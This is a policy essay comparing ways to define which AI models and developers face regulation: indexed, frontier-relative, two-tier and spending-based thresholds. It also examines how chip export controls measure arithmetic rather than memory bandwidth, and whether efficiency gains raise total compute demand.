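From 2025 onwards the medians barely change, which would let a regulator plan its staffing. By contrast, the same forecast has 48 new models passing 10^25 FLOP in 2028. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is more than two people per new model if there are 15 a year, and less than one if there are 48.

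However, the steady medians come largely from the forecast's assumption that training compute will be divided among models of different sizes in the same way every year. Under that assumption, when total compute grows, every model gets bigger and the number of models close in size to the largest stays the same.

The forecast for 2024 is higher because Kumar and Manning fixed that year's largest run at the estimated size of GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This was about a tenth of the year's training compute, and less than Gemini Ultra had used the year before. This low maximum put 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, about twice as many as in later years. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 also varied, from 7 to 19, and the count for 2021 was more than double the median forecast.

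The number of covered models therefore stays steady only if the largest run grows about as fast as total training compute. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the growth of pre-training runs was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. If leading models are now near 10^27 FLOP, the largest runs have kept growing since then. But developers could still use most of their new chips for inference and experiments.

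In that case a frontier-relative threshold would behave like a fixed one. More developers would come within a tenth of the largest run each year, while better methods made the models below the threshold more capable. An indexed threshold would continue to fall, though perhaps too quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some improvements depend on scale, efficiency would improve more slowly once runs stopped growing, and the index would need a lower g.

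### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Neither formula accounts for inference scaling. Ord suggested covering models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training had prepared them to benefit from heavy inference. By his rule of thumb, a model at 10^24 needs about 720 times the usual inference to perform like one at 10^26. The lower threshold therefore accounts for users who run that much more inference on a task.

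When Ord proposed this in February 2025, reasoning models were still new. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would apply to most models, and the two tiers would nearly amount to a single threshold of 10^24. That threshold would cover DeepSeek's R1 and the two largest models distilled from it, but not the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, even though it came close to R1 on MATH.

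Ord recognised that this design is more complicated and has fewer bright lines. Someone has to decide when post-training has prepared a model for heavy inference, and very little post-training may be enough, as DeepSeek's distilled models show. If a company published a model's weights without this preparation, someone else could do it later.

The two tiers are also fixed. If efficiency improves 3× a year, both thresholds go out of date as fast as a single one would, even if the frontier stalls. To keep them current, a legislature would have to index them as well.

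### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers whatever the size of their individual models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

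Proponents of a trigger based on a company's spending expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the leading models. Legislators who are not AI specialists can also follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods.

A spending trigger avoids questions about what compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer that restarts training from an earlier checkpoint after a failure should count the repeated stretch twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its inference might count as training. And if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, it is unclear whether the law should cover a successor that uses the design to stay below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be regulated in one state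 and exempt in another with almost the same law.

Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithmic secret from a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because their products change constantly and a failure in one process can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, which do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, are regulated product by product.

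Regulating companies rather than individual models also simplifies routine reporting. Under a model-based rule, regulators have to decide when an update is large enough to count as a new model. Under a company-based rule, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, regardless of how it divides them into models.

A company might try to evade the threshold by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This seems right for the leading companies.

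They accept that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous models from smaller developers spread widely, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" to that problem. They would still regulate the leading companies separately, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

The gap could already be large. At Heim and Koessler's prices, which are on the low side, a company whose total spending is far below $1 billion could train a model with nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP for $200 million. The state laws would cover that model, but the sample statute would exempt its developer. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the same $200 million will buy about 76 times as much effective compute three years later. A spending threshold may keep identifying the largest companies for years, but the models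 it exempts will keep getting more capable.

Anthropic has moved from a test based only on company finances to one that also counts training compute. Its July 2025 proposal covered companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, as reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

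Requiring both tests protects start-ups. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei defends such exemptions against the charge that Anthropic wants rules only large companies can afford. He says the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. But requiring both tests also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, however much compute it used. The framework acknowledges that the FLOP needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense. A law could cover more of these cases by applying to companies that meet either test, with lighter duties for those that meet only the compute test.

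### What developers and outsiders can know

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 contains useful criteria for comparing these designs. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

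An indexed threshold with a published schedule does well on all three. A developer can look up the threshold for any future date and compare it with the training plan. A threshold that falls by a factor of 3 each year drops about 9% a month, so a run could begin below it and finish above it. The law could avoid this by applying the threshold in force on the day training starts. The schedule involves no company secrets, although researchers could estimate g much better if companies published their training compute.

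Developers would have less warning under a frontier-relative threshold. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would check the size of the largest model and, for the next three months, cover every new model at least a tenth as large. Companies often plan training runs more than three months ahead. The threshold also depends on the size of the largest run, which the leading company probably keeps secret. If the regulator's estimate of that size is three times too high, the threshold will be too.

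Such a threshold would also let one company change other companies' duties. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and a company trains a new model with 5 × 10^27. The threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, so future models trained with 3 × 10^26 are exempt, whether they come from the company or its rivals. A regulator could reduce this problem by using the fifth-largest run, or the average of several, but it would need more secret figures.

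Companies know their budgets in advance, so they can easily predict whether an entity-based rule will apply to them. Revenue is easy to check because accountants audit it. Spending on general-purpose AI research is harder to verify in a company that does many other things. Under the two-tier design, a developer can predict how the rule will apply only if it has already decided how it will use post-training.

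### Who may change the number

The EU has the strongest power to revise its thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend them through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these itself, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block them. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, Article 3(64) also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal category moves with the frontier even while the number in Article 51 stays the same.

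A recital in the EU AI Act calls the threshold initial and says it should change with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". These two reasons can conflict, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. In its published answers to questions about the law, the European Commission leans towards the frontier-relative view. It says it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models, but has so far left it at 10^25 FLOP.

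The Commission has also looked for measures to use alongside compute. In October 2025 its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced a set of outside studies on compute, capability, modified models and the number of people a model reaches. One study in the Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on tests such as GPQA and HumanEval, a programming benchmark, into a single measure. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as high as a reference model chosen by the regulator.

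If the regulator kept the same reference model for years, the rule would keep applying at the same level of capability, as an index is meant to do, but picking a new leading model each year would make the rule follow the frontier.

California's review has much less force because it can lead only to recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Responding to an earlier California policy report in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo had stressed the need for a capable body to update regularly which models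 a policy covers. The Reason Foundation, which generally favours light regulation, also thinks the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition up to date.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress assign the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to write a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities that make models dangerous. That body would consult companies and have a process for updating the definition regularly. A federal definition could keep the states' definitions from diverging.

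American agencies also revise rules slowly. LawAI explains that an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. If the process took two years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, or a hundredfold if it improved 10× a year. Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or waiving some steps.

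Courts might also reject the new number. Until 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright*. LawAI cites a 2010 energy regulation that defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too large, and the agency won because the court deferred to it. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better. If Congress passed a law like the May 2024 version of SB 1047, an agency that announced a new FLOP figure each year could face a similar challenge, unless the law expressly authorized it to set the figure.

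Giving an agency broad power over the definition is risky, partly because the Supreme Court may tighten the limits on how much policymaking Congress can delegate. LawAI expects that a major AI law might then need to give the agency real guidance on the definition. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overbroad discretion. A formula written into the statute avoids most of the delegation problem, because the agency only does the arithmetic or, for a frontier-relative threshold, estimates the largest run.

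But the authority to change the number may not be enough. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and LawAI writes that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. An agency that could adjust only the FLOP figure would have the same problem if capability came to depend mainly on distillation or inference.

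The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027, but 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency acted. A legislature worried about efficiency gains could instead make the threshold fall each year by a modest factor, such as 2×, unless the agency published reasons to stop it. If the agency delayed, the law would then cover more models instead of missing capable ones. Companies that thought the threshold was falling too fast would also have a reason to publish their training compute.

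## Do chip export controls lose force when capability moves to inference?

Export controls apply to chips for inference as well as training, so they avoid the gap that inference scaling opened in training thresholds. But American officials originally based them on arithmetic speed, and a chip that is slow at arithmetic can still generate text quickly if it has fast memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, can serve a single user faster than the H100, which the controls kept out of China.

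The controls therefore do little to stop someone who needs only a few answers. But serving hundreds of millions of people, or running large numbers of agents, takes a great many chips, and China is short of both chips and the memory that goes into them.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A chip stores a model's parameters in memory separate from the processor that does the arithmetic, and it has to move them to the processor before using them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move them.

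When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, all the tokens are available at once. The chip can load each parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the loading. When the model writes its answer, a stage called decode, each new token depends on the ones before it. The chip must load the parameters again for every token and performs only about two operations with each parameter, so the processor is idle most of the time.

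Take a model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each. Every new token requires the chip to read 30 gigabytes, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 30 gigabytes

The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4.0 terabytes per second and can generate at most 133 tokens a second. The H100 has 3.35 terabytes per second and can generate at most 112. The H100 can perform 6.7 times as many 8-bit operations per second, but generating tokens uses only about a third of 1% of that capacity. The H100 is faster at processing a long prompt. A 10,000-token prompt requires 6 × 10^14 operations, which take at least 0.3 seconds on the H100 and 2 seconds on the H20.

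Companies that serve many users get more tokens from each chip by batching, which means generating the next token for many conversations at once. The chip still reads the 30 gigabytes once per step but produces a token for every user in the batch. Adding users increases total output until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at about 37 users on the H20 and 295 on the H100.

| Users served at once | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
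|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 112 |
| 32 | 4,300 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 4,900 | 11,200 |
| 300 | 4,900 | 33,000 |

In the table, the H100 regains its full advantage with large batches, but the table leaves out the KV cache, the data a model stores for each conversation. The chip must also read this cache for every token, and each user needs a separate one. If each user's cache takes up 1 gigabyte, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for the model and 50 users, and an H20 with 96 gigabytes has room for the model and 66. Each chip reads its whole memory about 42 times a second, so the H100 generates about 2,100 tokens a second in total and the H20 about 2,750.

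The H20 can therefore keep its lead when serving many users if their conversations are long, as they often are with reasoning models and agents. It loses the lead when conversations are short or when the input is much longer than the output. These figures are upper limits, since real software never uses the full bandwidth.

### What the controls measured

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, requiring a licence for chips that combined fast arithmetic with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

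In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and set limits on two figures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, the level at which a data-centre chip needs a licence regardless of its size. The official definition, which the customs firm Gomsa (2026) reprints, uses the highest TPP for a chip that works at several bit lengths. The density limit stops manufacturers from dividing a powerful processor into several small chips that each stay below the TPP limit. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

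Nvidia built the H20 to stay under the export-control thresholds, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI accelerators. The rule covered stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. It exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, which contains HBM. The rule mainly hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which needed the stacks for their own products.

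The government closed the H20 gap in April 2025 by notifying Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This correction was sensible given reasoning models, but it lasted only about three months. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration then assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Nvidia still sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

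### The H200 and its bandwidth limit

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would deny such licences, but they now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the chips were already on sale in the United States.

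The next table shows how little the second limit restricts. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the specifications of the H200 and MI325X. Epoch AI gives those of the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT; TPP for these two is calculated from their arithmetic speed. The last column repeats the single-user calculation for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Most tokens per second for one user |
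|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 133 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 112 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 160 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 | 200 |
| *January 2026 limit* | *21,000* | *6.5* | *217* |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 | 267 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | 133 |

The B300 has about 2.6 times the permitted TPP but only 1.2 times the permitted bandwidth. A Chinese buyer limited to chips just under these limits therefore loses a lot of computing power but very little text-generation speed.

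The rule's other conditions restrict inference more, because they concern quantity and use. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for domestic use. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must check samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

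Approvals far exceeded deliveries. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The entries in the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

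Beijing was part of the reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China admitted the chips under its own licences, and that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

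Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's next quarter, but on November 17 the company announced that it was ending the shipments (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said its forecasts no longer included revenue from them (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). If an H200 costs about $30,000, the $2.4 billion would buy around 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

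Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) counts this among the main ways they kept close to the American frontier, along with smuggled chips and distillation. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 758 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one.

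This rule also measures only arithmetic performance. It applies to chips in an export category that BIS defined by TPP and density, and the H20 falls just outside it. A foreign data centre of H20s therefore appears to be exempt, though its owner might still need a licence for other reasons. Even if H20s counted, the limit of 12 million TPP would allow 5,067 of them, with 5.6 times the combined memory bandwidth of 758 H200s. A limit that also counted bandwidth would suit inference better.

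### What DeepSeek-V3 shows about the controls

The best-known evidence against the controls concerns training. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it later built R1, and reported that training had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. That would have taken less than two months on the cluster of 2,048 chips it used. Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or somewhat worse on many benchmarks.

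The formula 6 × parameters × tokens helps explain the elevenfold difference. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Training compute in FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
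| FLOP per second achieved by each chip | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

The chips ran at nearly the same speed, so DeepSeek saved time almost entirely by needing fewer operations. This algorithmic progress would have saved an American company just as much time.

One reading is that the controls failed, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model close to the best of its time with a modest number of legally sold chips. The 2022 rule relied on slower links between chips to handicap large training runs, but DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that mostly worked around them.

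The controls may instead have raised DeepSeek's costs without stopping it. V3 did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used. The similar training speeds therefore suggest that DeepSeek's chips were idle more of the time, perhaps because of their slower links, though V3's design also requires more traffic between chips. The 2.788 million hours exclude earlier experiments, which also needed chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

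The second reading fits the evidence better, because the H800 is a poor test of strict controls. It was legal to export to China until October 2023 and had the full arithmetic speed of an H100. V3 shows that a limit on chips can't stop a company from completing one efficient training run once the country has a few thousand good chips. It is much weaker evidence of how many people the company can serve afterwards. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware in 2025.

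### Weaker chips can do the work

Inference is easier than training to spread over many weak or distant chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow links slow down the whole run. Requests from different users are independent, so a company can process them in different cities. A large model may still need several chips working closely together for each request, but far fewer than a large training run needs.

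For some models, the H20 is even more convenient than the H100. At 8 bits each, V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory and can hold them all, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has only 640.

Chinese companies have also adapted how they serve models. SemiAnalysis mentions large batches and "disaggregated serving", in which one group of chips processes prompts and another generates the answers. Huawei designed its latest processor around this division, and Epoch AI describes two versions with the same arithmetic speed. The Ascend 950PR, meant for processing prompts, has cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, meant for work that depends more on bandwidth, has 4 terabytes per second. Huawei can therefore save its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the stage that needs it most.

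Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's equivalent connects 72. With 910C chips, which each have 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, CloudMatrix has about twice the total bandwidth of 72 Nvidia B300s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT may match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar, although the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. This comparison assumes the 950DT costs $20,000, but the chip has no authoritative price yet.

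The usual measure of a country's computing power doesn't capture these strengths. Analysts convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it generates text faster for a single user.

One chip can be enough for someone with few tasks. In the example with long conversations, an H20 generates about 2,750 tokens a second in total for 66 users. If one person used it to run 66 attempts at a task in parallel, it would take about five hours to generate 50 million tokens, the budget in some of AISI's hacking tests. The attempts may fail because a 30-billion-parameter model isn't good enough, but export controls on new chips would not be the cause.

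### Serving a country takes quantity

A company with millions of users needs many H20s to serve them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. If 1% of them were waiting for text at the same moment, the example model would need about 52,000 H20s. A model with ten times the memory traffic per user would need more than half a million, and agents that work all day would raise the number further.

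Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory bandwidth is a fairer measure for generating text, and it can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's production figures.

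| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Total bandwidth, million terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 1.4 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled for 80,000 | 1.3 |
| All | 1.5 million | | 3.9 |

If every Nvidia chip had the B300's bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, Nvidia's total would be about 47 million terabytes per second, and Huawei's would be about 8% of that. The true percentage is probably lower, since Nvidia's newest chips are faster and some of the 950DTs may have less memory than the full version. Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is therefore roughly twice as high when measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic, but Nvidia's total is still more than ten times Huawei's.

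The estimate also shows how much Huawei depends on foreign memory. About half of the bandwidth comes from chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's compute output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The December 2024 memory rule thus restricts the component that inference needs most, and it has probably become more important as capability has moved to inference. The rule will lose some force as Chinese factories expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

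Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed sales abroad, which is consistent with a shortage. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*), half of what Epoch AI estimates for the year's production. Together, the chips would match about 80,000 H100s in arithmetic but as many as 190,000 in bandwidth, so they would suit serving models much better than training them.

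Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* gives a more optimistic account of Chinese hardware, reporting that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The chips could still be in short supply, since the report covers what they can do and not how many there are. Software is another handicap. Epoch AI calls the programming tools for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

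### Horinger and the length of the delay

Satellite images give a separate check on the production estimates. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s now and will have 141,000 in early 2028. The largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind on this measure.

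Electricity doesn't explain the gap in AI chips between China and the United States. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller difference than the one in chips.

The comparison is more relevant to training than to inference. A company training one very large model benefits from having its chips in one place, but it can serve customers from dozens of smaller sites. For inference, China's total stock of chips matters more than the number at its largest site, and that stock includes Nvidia chips bought before the controls, smuggled in, or rented abroad.

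American licensing decisions could quickly change China's total computing power. The 879,868 approved chips, if all were H200s, would equal Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for strict controls, warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in output would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output in 2027, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that the present gap is about 25-fold.

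If inference keeps getting cheaper, a supplier with less computing power can eventually do the work that a larger supplier does today. Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If Chinese companies benefited fully from that fall, a supplier with a twenty-fifth of the computing power could do the same amount of work at a fixed level of capability 17 to 24 months later. The delay would be longer if much of the saving came from new chips that China could not buy, and shorter if Chinese companies kept finding ways around the controls.

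## Do efficiency gains reduce the total demand for compute?

If AI tasks need a tenth as much compute, the world could do the same work with a tenth of the chips, or people could find so many new uses for AI that they need more chips than before. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while the price of a given level of performance kept falling. But studies of how customers respond to prices suggest that better algorithms caused only a small part of that growth. Cheaper hardware, models that can do new kinds of work, and investment probably contributed more.

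### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last, the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that coal consumption had soared after James Watt made the steam engine more efficient, because cheaper power made engines worth running in many more industries. Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so they must have been making over 30 times as much iron.

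Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound. It often offsets only part of the saving. If a new car needs half as much petrol per kilometre and its owner drives 20% further, petrol consumption still falls by 40%. The Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox, is a rebound so large that total consumption rises. For that to happen here, the car's owner would have to drive more than twice as far.

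Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If e is 1.3, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.3%. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g, and the price of a task falls by the same factor. People then buy g^e times as many tasks, and each task takes 1/g as much compute, so

change in total compute = g^e × (1/g) = g^(e−1)

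When efficiency improves, total compute rises if the elasticity of demand, e, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With a tenfold efficiency gain, an elasticity of 1.3 doubles total compute and one of 0.7 halves it. The halving still includes a large rebound, since total compute would have fallen by 90% if people had bought no extra tasks.

The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. If costs fall tenfold but prices fall only about 3.2-fold (the square root of ten), the exponent becomes e/2 − 1, and the elasticity e must be at least 2, rather than 1, to keep total compute from falling.

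| Elasticity | Total compute if the price falls tenfold | Total compute if the price falls 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10× | 0.10× |
| 0.7 | 0.50× | 0.22× |
| 1.0 | 1.0× | 0.32× |
| 1.3 | 2.0× | 0.45× |
| 2.0 | 10× | 1.0× |

It also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price, that suppliers can provide more computing without charging more for it, and that nothing else affecting demand changes. The last assumption doesn't hold in Jevons's own example either, because the market for iron was also growing for other reasons, such as the spread of railways. More efficient furnaces therefore can't account for the whole increase in coal use.

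### What has happened to prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a whole benchmark fell, for a given score, between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Its main results cover only models that beat every earlier model on either price or score.

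| Benchmark | Annual fall in price, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The last column is their estimate of algorithmic progress in inference, about 3× a year. They used open-weight models because anyone can host one, so competition should keep prices close to costs. The estimate depends heavily on which models they included. When they used every open-weight model in their data, it dropped to 1.9× on the mathematics test and 0.85× on the science test, where prices fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than the cost of hardware. The main results should be more relevant to buyers who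 want the cheapest adequate model, but 3× describes the best offers available, not the typical one.

Epoch AI had earlier found much faster price declines, from 9× to 900× a year depending on the level of performance. Those figures are based on the price per token, so they don't account for newer models often generating far more tokens per answer.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to cost. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and that of its mid-range model by 20%, but left the price of its best model unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Google, by contrast, scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on December 1, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. These changes reflect competition and sales strategy at least as much as efficiency, so the formula's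 step from lower cost to lower price is unreliable.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. With that cost held constant, performance on the science test improved only about half as fast.

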